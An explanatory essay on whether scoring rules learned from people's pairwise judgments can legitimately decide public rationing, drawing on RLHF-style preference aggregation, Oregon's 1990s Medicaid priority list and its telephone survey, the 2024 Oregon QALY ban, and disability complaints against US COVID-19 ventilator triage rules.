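# Can objectives learned from people's preferences legitimately decide public rationing?

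## Learned objectives and who decides on rationing

In public rationing, a government or a body acting under its rules distributes something when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it, such as ventilators in a pandemic, donor organs, treatments under a state insurance programme or donated food. Legislatures, agencies, hospitals and committees have mostly written the priority rules themselves. Researchers and some agencies are now trying another method. They ask people to judge example cases, use the answers to estimate how much weight each consideration should get, and have a computer apply those weights to real cases. The result is a *learned objective*, a numerical goal or scoring rule whose weights come from people's judgments and not directly from an authority. The dispute is over whether a learned objective can legitimately decide who gets priority or can only inform the people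 who decide.

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. Patient A is 70, and doctors put the chance of survival at 60% with the ventilator and 5% without it. Patient B is 40, and the chances are 80% and 40%. These are factual estimates, which doctors make from test results (often with the SOFA score, a measure of organ dysfunction) and can check against the outcomes of earlier patients. But two doctors who agree on every figure can still disagree about who should get the ventilator. One might choose A, who is in greater need and gains more from the machine, 55 percentage points against 40, so that treating A saves more lives on average: 1.00 expected survivors, against 0.85 if B gets it. The other might choose B, who is more likely to leave the hospital alive and probably has more years ahead. A hospital could also set all these considerations aside and treat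 whoever arrived first, or toss a coin.

Institutions have used every one of these principles somewhere. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) sorts them by drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster. American homelessness services mostly serve the most vulnerable first. Some selective public schools take the pupils who will end up strongest, whether or not the school adds much. Battlefield medics and overfull intensive care units tend to pick patients in the middle of the range, where treatment makes the most difference. Organs from deceased donors commonly go to sicker patients, even though transplanting healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall. Das explains that people find it harmful to live with the feeling that society could abandon them. Better predictions of survival would not settle how to weigh that harm against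 better overall results.

Das therefore treats defining a good outcome and predicting it as separate tasks. But they are not fully separate, because predicting survival requires choosing how long a patient must survive. A hospital that counts patients alive at discharge will rank people differently from one that counts patients alive after five years.

### From judgments to a score

The designers of a learned objective first choose its features, the facts about each patient that the score may use. In the ventilator case, they might allow only age and how much a ventilator would improve the patient's chance of survival. They make this value choice before respondents answer any questions. Respondents who think that arrival time or having small children at home should count cannot express that view if the feature is missing. Excluding a feature also does not guarantee that it has no influence.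 A score that ignores disability but uses expected length of life may still rank many disabled patients lower.

Somebody then has to choose the respondents: patients, intensive-care doctors, taxpayers, or whoever signs up on a survey website. Much of the recent thinking about this step comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method by which companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right choice depends on what the answers are for. Designers who want to reproduce their own judgment should choose people who think as they do, while those who want evidence about a fact should choose people who know about it. If the answers are meant to show what a community believes, or to bind that community, the respondents should normally be a random or representative sample of it. Cheap samples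 are rarely representative. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a system trained on pooled answers from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining those answers, not the preferences of society. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes selecting or reweighting respondents by sortition, the lottery used to choose members of citizens' assemblies, before fitting anything. That may improve the sample, but it doesn't change the feature list.

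The next step is *preference elicitation*, which means asking people structured questions, usually choices between two options, to estimate what they value. Respondents see pairs of invented patients and say who should get the ventilator. The questions are about cases instead of principles because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can state the rule behind it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain for chatbots in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

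How designers word the question matters a good deal. "Which patient would you save?", "Which patient would most people save?" and "As a representative of your community, which patient should have priority?" are different questions, and a respondent could honestly answer them differently. Designers also decide which respondents to trust. Coyne describes how OpenAI, in its 2022 InstructGPT project, tended to turn away prospective raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That was consistent with OpenAI's stated aim of training the model on its own researchers' preferences, but the same filter would ruin a study of what the public thinks about rationing ventilators.

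The answers now have to become numbers. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option a score, r, and ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a respondent picks one option over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual answers most probable. To score patients no respondent has seen, the designers let r depend on the features. If the fit gives 0.05 for each percentage point of survival gained and minus 0.02 for each year of age, then A scores 0.05 × 55 − 0.02 × 70 = 1.35, and B scores 0.05 × 40 − 0.02 × 40 = 1.20. The gap is 0.15, so the formula predicts that 54% of respondents would choose A. If each year of age counted twice as much, A would score −0.05 and B 0.40,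 and the predicted share for A would drop to 39%.

A *reward model* is a model trained on people's judgments to score options in this way, so that another system can maximise the score. In chatbot training, the options are possible answers, and the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring ones. In rationing, the options are patients or ways of dividing a supply, and an allocation program searches for the highest score.

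Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method, which gives each option a single score, treats respondents as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared view. In the example, it treats the 46% who would choose B as noise, but they may consistently believe that the young should come first.

Combining such people's conflicting judgments into one ranking or score is called *aggregation*, and it applies a voting rule whether or not anybody chose one. Halpern and colleagues explain that when each option can take any score and there are many answers, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda score, the share of comparisons an option wins against randomly drawn alternatives. For example, five people might compare three rules for allocating the ventilator. Three of them rank best outcome first, greatest benefit second and a lottery last. The other two rank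 greatest benefit first, the lottery second and best outcome last. Best outcome beats each rival by three votes to two, but greatest benefit gets the top score because it wins 70% of its comparisons, while best outcome wins only 60%.

If the designers first reduce each pair to its majority winner, as many chatbot developers do, best outcome wins instead. It also wins if they drop the lottery from the questionnaire, although nobody had ranked the lottery first. Borda scoring favours what most people can live with, while majority counting favours what wins each head-to-head contest. Both are defensible, and the designers cannot tell from the five people's answers which to use. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that averaging and majority voting both suppress minority values and resolve real conflicts by counting heads. The objection has force, but it applies to elections too, though the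 losers of an election know that they have lost a vote and can fight the next one.

The last step, optimisation, can turn small differences in opinion into large differences in outcome. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider a population that divides almost evenly between two options. A system that maximises the fitted score picks the slightly more popular option every time, and a tiny shift of opinion across the halfway line reverses the result. A single ventilator can't be divided, but if 54% of people favour patient A, a hospital facing a hundred similar pairs could either give every ventilator to the patient like A or draw lots weighted 54 to 46. Kim and colleagues prefer methods that keep outcomes closer to the proportions of opinion. Somebody also decides, before any answers are collected, whether a near-even split should lead to an all-or-nothing rule.

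### What gives anyone the right to decide

*Legitimacy* is the right of a body or procedure to make a binding decision. A decision can be good or popular even if whoever made it had no such right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions keep confusing legitimacy with the quality of decisions, as if accuracy, expertise or efficiency conferred a right to rule. They ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail. Joe has no right to set it even if he judges risk better than Smith does.

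Legitimacy can mean at least three things in arguments about rationing. One is legal authorisation, which means that a constitution or statute, or a body acting under one, has conferred the power to decide. Automation can blur this, because it brings in outside experts who make policy choices that nobody authorised them to make. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, which gave its maker influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. By the same reasoning, a law that lets a health department set priorities for ventilators does not obviously authorise the research team that chose the model's features.

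People also call a decision legitimate when the procedure behind it was fair and accountable, meaning that the decision-maker gave notice and reasons, treated like cases alike, and let people challenge the result. In health care, the best-known list of such conditions is "accountability for reasonableness". A lawfully appointed agency can fail to meet these conditions by keeping its formula secret.

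Social scientists, following Max Weber, tend to define legitimacy as acceptance by those affected, which is also the sense that a survey measures most easily. But acceptance is the weakest ground for a right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt note that the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until the misconduct came out, and automated systems attract unearned trust because they look objective and outsiders often cannot inspect them. Acceptance still matters in practice, since a scheme that patients and doctors reject will not last long. But approval from questionnaire respondents does not show that the patients whom the score ranks last approve. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should follow, adds that majorities have often endorsed exclusionary rules.

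Partly for that reason, democracies divide responsibility for rationing among several institutions. Legislatures choose general principles in public, answer for them at elections, and can protect some interests even if most respondents would not.

Two American laws against disability discrimination often come up in rationing disputes. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local government services, including health care, and private businesses open to the public, including hospitals and doctors' offices, according to the Justice Department's *Introduction to the Americans with Disabilities Act*. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers any programme that receives federal money, so it applies to most hospitals.

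Agencies turn such principles into rules. In 2024 the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 504 that covers, among other things, crisis standards of care, the American rules for hospitals when demand exceeds supply. Hospitals and other recipients of HHS money may not base treatment decisions on a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less or a judgment that the person will burden others. They also may not use methods of valuing treatments in a discriminatory way, for instance by limiting access with a measure that places a lower value on extending disabled people's lives. A learned objective must comply with these limits however its respondents voted.

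Courts hear challenges from people whom a rule harms and from governments that think an agency has gone too far. Three states sued over the 2024 rule's requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) reports that a federal court in Texas struck those provisions on 23 September 2026 at the joint request of the states and the Justice Department, and stresses that both statutes stand unchanged. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026) had noted that the settlement left the rest of the rule alone, so the provisions on treatment and valuation survived. DREDF (2026), a disability rights organisation, condemned a later HHS rule that removes people with gender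 dysphoria from the protection. All three organisations dislike these outcomes, but each change came from an identifiable public body, and opponents knew where to direct their objections.

Ethics committees work more closely with individual patients. The HHS regulations contain a voluntary model for hospitals that treat disabled newborns. The model committee has at least seven members, including a doctor, a nurse, a lawyer, a disability representative and a lay member of the community. It recommends policies, advises when doctors consider withholding life-sustaining treatment, and later reviews the records. In each case one member acts as special advocate for the infant. Such a committee can notice things that no feature list contains. But committees can also go badly wrong, and anyone who defends human discretion against formulas has to address the standard example, the Seattle committee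 that chose who would get dialysis in the 1960s. Das recounts that it relied heavily on judgments of social worth, in which economic status counted for much.

In public forums, residents hear evidence and argue with one another before giving a view. Unlike a committee or a set of pairwise choices, these forums show ordinary people's reasons and give some sign of whether those reasons hold up when others disagree. Their conclusions bind nobody unless a body with the power to decide has agreed to follow them.

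### Evidence, default or final decision

How much legitimacy a learned objective needs depends on how it is used. If it is used as evidence, a legislature or ethics committee treats the fitted weights much like a poll, asks who answered and what they were asked, and remains free to reject the result. The body that already had the right to decide keeps it, and a skewed sample does limited damage as long as that body knows about the skew.

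A learned objective can serve as a default that someone may override. The score ranks the patients, and a doctor or committee departs from the ranking for stated reasons. Much then depends on practical details, such as who may override the ranking, how quickly, and whether they must justify themselves only when they disagree with the computer. If two patients are deteriorating at three in the morning and staff have no time to use their right of override, the default in effect becomes the decision.

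The score can also be the final decision, with nobody reviewing the individual case. If the respondents' judgments are supposed to give that decision its authority, Coyne's conditions become hard to meet. The respondents must be a random or representative group, something like a small legislature, and whoever holds the power must have agreed to let them exercise it. Governments delegate power in this way when they set up independent agencies. But people who compared pairs of invented patients may not have known that they were legislating, and the designers will have chosen the features, wording and voting rule themselves. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which designers credit the respondents with a decision that the designers largely controlled.

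The same weights can play different roles in making policy and in deciding individual cases. A legislature might treat them as evidence, debate and amend them, and enact a formula, which a computer then applies to each patient without appeal. The formula's authority would come from the legislature, not the survey. Patients could complain to their representatives about the weights, but they would have no one to complain to about how the formula treated an unusual case.

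## Oregon's ranked list of Medicaid treatments

Between 1989 and 1993, Oregon tried something close to a learned objective. The state ranked medical treatments, at first with the help of a telephone survey, so that Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans, could cover more people for fewer services. States run Medicaid and the federal government helps fund it, so Oregon needed federal permission. Federal officials refused in 1992, largely because of how the ranking treated life with a disability.

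Before the plan, Oregon rationed Medicaid more crudely. In 1987 the legislature stopped paying for organ transplants, which about 11 Medicaid patients a year were expected to need, and moved the $1.1 million to prenatal care for more than 1,500 women. Late that year the state refused to fund a bone marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA* (Roggin, 1994) recounts that he died with $20,000 of the $100,000 cost still to be raised, although the state's health commission later noted that he had been a poor candidate for the operation.

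John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was also president of the state senate, wanted a more orderly way to save money. According to Bodenheimer's *The Oregon Health Plan* (1997), he saw three options: removing people from Medicaid, paying doctors less, or covering fewer treatments. He thought covering fewer treatments would do the least harm, provided the least effective ones were cut first. A 1989 law opened Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, at a time when only 57% of them qualified. It also set up an unpaid commission of five doctors, four consumers, a nurse and a social worker to rank treatments by importance. The legislature would then draw a line across the list where the money ran out.

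### Building the list

The commission ranked condition-treatment pairs, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. It first tried a formula that weighed cost against benefit but abandoned it. According to Roggin, an initial ranking placed treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches above treatments for cystic fibrosis and AIDS.

For the list that went to Washington, the commissioners sorted 709 pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to the individual patient and its place in basic care, with weights of 40, 20 and 40. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery ranked first, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. The commissioners set this order before any survey weight entered the calculation.

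Within each category, the commission ranked pairs by *net benefit*, the patient's expected quality of life with treatment minus the expected quality without it. Panels of doctors estimated the chance of each outcome, and the commission took the value of each outcome from the telephone survey.

Then the commissioners moved whatever looked out of place on the list. They considered public health, cost, how common and treatable a condition was, and what would happen if nobody treated it, and they generally put prevention ahead of later treatment. They moved 40% of the condition-treatment pairs by at least 50 places. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 lines, though the commission had recommended funding the first 640.

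After changes on that scale, the survey had limited influence on the final order of treatments. The Office of Technology Assessment (1992), which gave Congress technical advice, concluded in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* that net benefit was not an important determinant of that order.

### The telephone survey

The commission adapted its survey from the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. The scale describes a person's health on a given day by mobility, physical activity, social activity and one symptom. Each limitation or symptom has a negative weight, and the score is 1 plus these weights, where 1 means perfect health and 0 means death. With the California weights, a person who has a cough (−0.257), spends most of the day in bed (−0.077) and cannot work but can look after themselves (−0.061) scores 0.605.

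Multiplying such a score by the number of years a person spends in that state gives a number of *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Ten years at 0.6 count as six QALYs, the same as six years in perfect health. Roggin lists the familiar objection that adding up QALYs across patients ranks a treatment giving one person ten QALYs above a treatment giving nine people one each.

Oregon collected its own weights through a telephone survey in early 1990. Interviewers from Oregon State University made about 4,500 calls to randomly generated numbers and completed 1,001 interviews, each lasting 30 to 40 minutes. They asked respondents to rate 6 limitations and 23 symptoms or problems from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, "good health", imagining that each was permanent and that they had no others. The interviewers said the answers would help the commission plan health programmes, but did not mention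 that the ratings would help decide which treatments poor people could have.

Respondents rated symptoms numerically instead of choosing between pairs, as they would for a Bradley–Terry model. To get the weight for a symptom, the researchers subtracted each respondent's rating of the best possible health from their rating of the symptom, divided by 100, and averaged the results over all respondents. Someone who rated the best possible health at 90 and trouble talking at 72 contributed −0.18.

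Period pain shows how the weights could move a treatment. The commission's medical estimates gave an untreated patient a 90% chance of discharge and pain and a 10% chance of sexual difficulties. With treatment those chances fell to 20% and 5%, and the patient had a 75% chance of perfect health. Women's ratings made the two states worth 0.693 and 0.744, so the calculation runs:

Without treatment: 0.90 × 0.693 + 0.10 × 0.744 = 0.698

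With treatment: 0.20 × 0.693 + 0.05 × 0.744 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.926

Net benefit: 0.926 − 0.698 = 0.228

Men rated both states as worse, at 0.649 and 0.694, which raises the net benefit to 0.261. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that using women's weights instead of the whole sample's would move the treatment down ten lines. The two rankings use the same medical facts and differ only in whose telephone survey answers set the weights.

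### Flaws in the weights

Some weights depended a good deal on the order of the questions. Respondents were asked about "losses of consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma" only as an addition to a description of someone already in a nursing home, confined to bed or a wheelchair and needing help to eat. They had little left to subtract, so loss of consciousness got a weight of −0.114, milder than the roughly −0.19 for a lisp, stutter or hoarseness. In California its weight was −0.407.

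The wheelchair questions, by contrast, probably produced penalties that were too heavy. Respondents directly compared the best possible health with being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else, and the resulting weight was −0.560 in Oregon, against −0.077 in California. The weight for using a walker or wheelchair under one's own control was −0.373 in Oregon, against −0.060 in California. Most of the other weights were similar in the two states, so these heavy penalties may reflect how the weights were calculated from the questionnaire as well as people's opinions of disability.

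About 38% of respondents also gave at least one illogical answer, such as rating the need for a wheelchair as worse than the need for both a wheelchair and help using the toilet. Half of respondents at or below the poverty line did so, compared with 37% of those above it. The commission kept every answer because it wanted a representative sample, and it reported that dropping the inconsistent ones made little difference. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that one way of correcting them would have moved 7% of the condition-treatment pairs by ten lines or more without changing what the state covered.

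The most damaging finding was that people who had lived with a health problem often rated it as less bad than people who had not. The two groups' ratings differed significantly for 12 of the health states, and the difference went in this direction in all 12. The 922 respondents who had never used a walker or wheelchair rated needing one at −0.385, while the 78 who had used one rated it at −0.238. A few smaller differences went the other way. For example, the 40 people who had needed help to eat or use the toilet rated this slightly worse than everyone else did. Experience is also an imperfect stand-in for disability, since someone who spent a month in a wheelchair after an accident would count as having experience.

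This gap can raise the value of one treatment and lower the value of another. Keeping someone out of a wheelchair is worth 0.385 per year by the ratings of people who have never used one, but only 0.238 by the ratings of people who have. Saving the life of someone who will use a wheelchair afterwards is worth 0.615 per year by the first set of ratings and 0.762 by the second. Ratings from people without experience of a disability therefore give more value to preventing it and less to saving the lives of people who have it.

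If the commission had ranked pairs by category and net benefit alone, switching to the ratings of experienced people would have moved 45 pairs by ten lines or more, usually down. Three treatments would have gained coverage and three would have lost it. The Office of Technology Assessment advised against using the weights to set priorities yet. It also questioned whether a single set of weights for everyone makes sense at all if groups differ this much.

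### The refusal of 3 August 1992

Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused Oregon permission about a week after most of the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. In the legal analysis attached to his letter, HHS (1992) found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's. HHS wrote that the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". It cited research showing that people without a disability systematically undervalue life with one, and noted that Oregon's commission had seen the same pattern in its own results.

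Oregon's lawyers did not dispute the bias. They argued that it had little effect on the final list. HHS replied with Oregon's own statistical analysis, in which a constant 0.5 replaced every value from the survey. More than 120 services would then move at least 30 places, more than 50 would move at least 50 places, and one would move 161 places. (Roggin credits this test to the department, but the department attributed it to Oregon.)

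The figures show that the survey mattered for roughly one service in six. But they are a poor measure of prejudice, because the constant also removes differences that everybody accepts. The law professor Alexander Capron objected, in an article that Roggin cites, that the constant falsely implies that people would regard all outcomes as equally beneficial. Substituting the ratings of experienced people is a better test of bias, and doing so had smaller effects.

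But HHS set a demanding standard by asking for evidence that impermissible factors had had no effect at all on the list. It told Oregon to redo the rankings without starting from the survey-based ones. Oregon had used its survey only as evidence, which commissioners could overrule and often did, but this did not satisfy HHS.

HHS also objected to values that residents had endorsed in open discussion. Between January and March 1990, the commission and a citizens' group held 47 community meetings, attended by more than 1,000 people. From these meetings, the survey and public hearings, the commission drew 13 values to guide the ranking, including "quality of life" and "ability to function". In HHS's view, those two values prized restored health and independence, and so expressly valued a person without a disability above a person with one.

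The department also complained that the hand adjustments had moved "severe or exacerbated conditions" down the list, and it called that phrase almost the definition of a disability. The commission explained that it wanted to prevent illness before it became severe. Both descriptions fit, because a rule that puts prevention first will tend to disadvantage people for whom prevention comes too late.

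HHS also objected to two particular rankings. Oregon would have paid for liver transplants for cirrhosis (line 366) but not for alcoholic cirrhosis (line 690), and HHS could find no medical reason for the difference. It suggested that Oregon could instead ask for evidence that a patient had enough social support to stay in rehabilitation, as Medicare did. Oregon would also have denied life support to the smallest babies born before 23 weeks, of whom only one in ten survived, by the state's figures. HHS thought this raised similar concerns under the ADA and conflicted with a 1984 law on medically fragile infants.

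Oregon could still ration treatments based on cost, the length of hospital stays, whether a treatment prevented death, and other neutral factors that did not particularly exclude disabled people.

### The case for Oregon

Supporters had a strong argument that the refusal harmed the people who most needed help. The Office of Technology Assessment told the press that the change was unambiguously good for the roughly 120,000 people who stood to gain insurance, but that it could not tell whether the gains outweighed the losses for people already on Medicaid. Al Gore, then a senator, attacked the plan for taking "from the poor, and only the poor, to help the poor", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*. Most of the people whose judgments shaped the list would never have their own care limited by it.

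The process was open, which Bodenheimer calls "a breath of fresh air", but he also reports that two thirds of the people at the community meetings worked in health care and only 5% were on Medicaid. The telephone sample was more representative. The Office of Technology Assessment found that being poor or on Medicaid made no difference to the weights once it controlled for other characteristics, so asking only poor people might not have changed the weights much.

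Some Oregonians suspected that President George Bush, who was running for re-election, did not want to be known as the "rationing president". Bodenheimer thought the legal grounds somewhat questionable. Sullivan gave a different account in a letter to the *New York Times*, which Terdal (2024) reproduced in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. He wrote that disability organisations had objected strongly and that Oregon would have faced a lawsuit that could have delayed the plan for years. The election may have affected the timing, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the next administration also raised disability objections even though it was friendlier to the plan.

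### The plan that went ahead

Oregon dropped the survey, along with "quality of life" and "ability to function". The new method ranked treatments by how well they prevented death, then by whether they returned patients to a symptom-free state, and then by cost. The Clinton administration approved the plan on 19 March 1993 with 29 conditions, one of which required Oregon to remove the symptom criterion because some disabled people can never be free of symptoms. The final formula ranked treatments only by how well they prevented death and by cost, and broke any remaining ties alphabetically.

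The formula was so simple that it left much of the ranking to the commissioners, who again adjusted the list by hand, this time using values such as maternity care, comfort care and prevention. The new list had 688 lines, and the state would fund 568 of them. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items ranked almost the same as before. That fits the view that the commissioners' judgment had determined the original order more than the survey had.

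The plan began on 1 February 1994, and by 1997 it had brought more than 100,000 people into Medicaid. Complaints about the list had become rare, partly because it was not applied rigidly. The state applied it strictly only to the 13% of patients whose doctors it paid directly. For everyone else, it paid health plans about 10% less and let them decide what to cover, and the plans' medical directors often approved treatments below the funding line. One plan paid $75,000 for chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour.

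### The 2024 ban on QALYs

Quality weights later returned because the commission's successor, the Health Evidence Review Commission, consulted published research that used them to judge whether treatments were worth their cost. An attempt to ban the weights failed after the state health agency called it too broad, according to The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory*. The agency supported a later, redrafted version, which both chambers passed in February 2024.

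The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1508* (2024) bars the commission from relying on a "quality of life in general measure" when it judges a treatment's value or cost-effectiveness or decides whether to recommend it. The term covers any assessment that values a year in perfect health more than a year in less than perfect health. The ban also covers research that relies on such a measure, and a similar clause applies to the state health agency when it sets benefits and controls access to them.

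The law still allows patients in clinical trials to rate their own pain, function and general health. The commission may also consider a study that mentions QALYs if a trained staff member who had no part in the recommendation finds that the QALYs did not influence the conclusions the commission relies on. Staff must then black out every reference to QALYs before the commissioners see the study.

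In one respect, the 2024 law's ban goes further than the objection to the 1990 survey, which was that healthy people misjudge disability. A state could meet that objection by surveying disabled people instead, but the law forbids any weight below 1 for this purpose, whoever supplied it. The rule protects disabled people from having their years counted for less, but it also makes some comparisons harder. A hip replacement may add no years of life, and a measure that values every year equally does not count its benefit to the patient.

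The ban took effect on 1 January 2025. In *Changes to HERC statute*, the commission's director, Gingerich (2024), summarised the response as "redact, report, insulate" and announced an advisory panel with a majority of disabled members. The commission must also report on whether its past use of the banned measures reduced disabled people's access to care. Gingerich noted that in most recent cases QALYs had supported wider coverage. If so, the ban may have removed evidence that was helping patients, though that doesn't answer the objection to cases where the evidence counted against them.

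The 2024 law left the ranked list in place, but a federal decision is about to end the list's main function. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that the state can no longer refuse a treatment because it ranks below the funding line. From 1 January 2027 the list will instead guide decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary. In *Notice of Intent*, Wilson (2026) puts the cost of covering the additional services at about 0.7% of what the state pays its health plans.

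## Disability complaints against American pandemic triage rules

In the spring of 2020, many American hospitals expected to run out of ventilators, and states published or revived rules for choosing among patients. The rules ranked patients by a score, as a learned objective would, although officials, doctors and ethicists set the points themselves. Disability organisations challenged the rules under some of the same laws that had stopped Oregon's list in 1992. The settlements show which facts about a patient federal officials would allow in a score. Researchers later tested whether the scores predicted death equally well for Black and white patients.

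Hospitals generally did not put the rules into effect, as Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) note in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*. The complaints were therefore about written plans, and the studies estimate what the plans would have done.

### How a triage rule worked

Triage rules applied to patients who already met the usual medical criteria for intensive care, and some began by excluding people with certain diagnoses. According to Pietrini, Lavazza and Farina (2022) in *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts*, a review in early 2020 found public ventilator guidelines in 26 states, 11 of which excluded some adults. Eight states listed irreversible severe neurological injury or disease, and three listed severe dementia.

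Staff then calculated a SOFA score for everyone else. The score gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, using measurements such as blood pressure, oxygen levels and creatinine (a sign of kidney function). The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total predicts a greater chance of dying in hospital. Most rules grouped the totals into priority tiers. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compared three widely copied systems. The top tier covered scores of 0 to 5 in a system from Pennsylvania, 0 to 7 in one from New York and 0 to 8 in one from Maryland, where researchers had consulted residents in public forums. A patient with a score of 7 would have been in the top tier under the New York and Maryland systems but in the second tier under the Pennsylvania system.

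The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also gave lower priority to patients with serious chronic illness, to favour people likely to live longer after leaving hospital. Many states listed further preferences to apply if patients still tied or supplies still fell short. *No protocol and no liability* (Caraccio, White and Jotwani, 2020) sets out the differences state by state. New York would put children first, Minnesota would favour younger people and key workers, and Colorado's list included pregnant women, first responders and people caring for others at home.

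Some plans took the final decision away from the bedside doctor. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan at Yale's hospitals, where at least one doctor and one nurse with no part in the patient's care would apply the rule. They could consult the intensive care doctors, an ethicist on call and a supervisor.

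### Two patients with the same pneumonia

Suppose a state gives each patient 1 to 4 points based on their SOFA score, using Pennsylvania's tiers (0–5, 6–8, 9–11, and 12 or more). It adds 2 points for any condition likely to shorten life in the long term, and the patient with the lowest total gets the ventilator. Patients C and D are both 45 and have equally severe pneumonia. Doctors estimate that each has a 70% chance of surviving it with a ventilator. Each has 5 SOFA points for lung, circulation and kidney function.

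SOFA measures the nervous system with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors designed for acute brain injury. The scale gives up to 4 marks for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement, so a healthy adult scores 15. C is fully alert and gets no SOFA points for the nervous system. D is just as alert but has cerebral palsy, and cannot speak in words or move on request. D scores 4, 2 and 5, a total of 11, and would have scored the same a year earlier. SOFA still counts this as 2 points of organ failure, which raises D's SOFA score from 5 to 7.

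C: first tier (1 point), no long-term condition (0 points), total 1

D: second tier (2 points), long-term condition (2 points), total 4

C gets the ventilator although both patients have the same chance of surviving the pneumonia. D's total would fall to 3 if the triage team measured D against D's own usual condition, or to 2 if the state instead dropped the long-term points. D would tie with C only if the state made both changes.

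Zhu, Brenna and colleagues (2022) raise the problem with the coma scale in *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks*, using cerebral palsy and intellectual disability as examples. How much the problem matters depends partly on the cut-offs between tiers. Under New York's, D's score of 7 would still have been in the top tier.

### What the settlements changed

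The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that enforces these laws, reminded hospitals in March 2020 that civil rights laws still applied in an emergency. Hospitals had to assess each patient individually on the best available objective evidence, and could not rely on stereotypes or judgments about a person's worth. Disability organisations had already begun to file complaints about state plans, and filed more over the following months.

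The first complaints were about rules that excluded patients by diagnosis. A 2010 Alabama plan allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia", and appeared to treat age as a possible ground for exclusion. The state had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old plan was still on some of its websites and it was unclear whether it still applied. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) records that the state agreed to take the plan down, to say publicly that it was not in effect, and not to single out disabilities or use age cut-offs in future. The Center for Public Representation, a disability rights group, welcomed the outcome but noted that the new guidelines did not address how hospitals should allocate ventilators.

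Pennsylvania's triage plan ranked people lower if they had any of the listed impairments. Advocates complained on 3 April 2020, and within two weeks the state had removed the automatic penalties and required individual assessments, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020). The state also agreed that nobody would be denied care because of an assessment of their quality of life.

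Exclusion by diagnosis and judgments about quality of life are closely related. Two law professors, Wolf and Hensel (2011), argued in *Valuing lives* that a category such as "severe cognitive impairment" is little help in predicting whether a patient will survive. It could cover Down's syndrome, schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease. Excluding such people without evidence about survival is in effect a judgment about which lives deserve saving.

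From June 2020 the settlements also restricted predictions about life after hospital. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) reports that Tennessee stopped counting long-term life expectancy and told doctors to consider only the risk of imminent death. Arizona's plan let hospitals consider long-term life expectancy and a patient's opportunity to experience "life stages". The Bazelon Center (2020), a legal advocacy group for people with mental disabilities, published a complaint arguing that both factors discriminated against older people and many disabled people, and would probably harm communities of colour too. Arizona dropped long-term predictions in May 2021.

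The settlements also stopped hospitals from ranking patients lower because they would need more resources. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) lists both "resource-intensity" and expected length of treatment among the criteria Utah removed. This change may lead to more deaths than any of OCR's other demands. If one patient needs a ventilator for twenty days and two others need it for ten days each, treating the first can mean that the other two die. Wolf and Hensel had thought that a limit on length of treatment might be lawful if good evidence supported it. In their view, a disabled patient who needs a few extra days is asking for a reasonable adjustment, but the claim weakens as the extra time grows.

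Some disabled people use a ventilator every day at home. Under the revised plans, a hospital should not take a ventilator that such a patient brought in and give it to someone with a better chance of survival. Without that protection, these patients would have risked losing their ventilators by seeking treatment.

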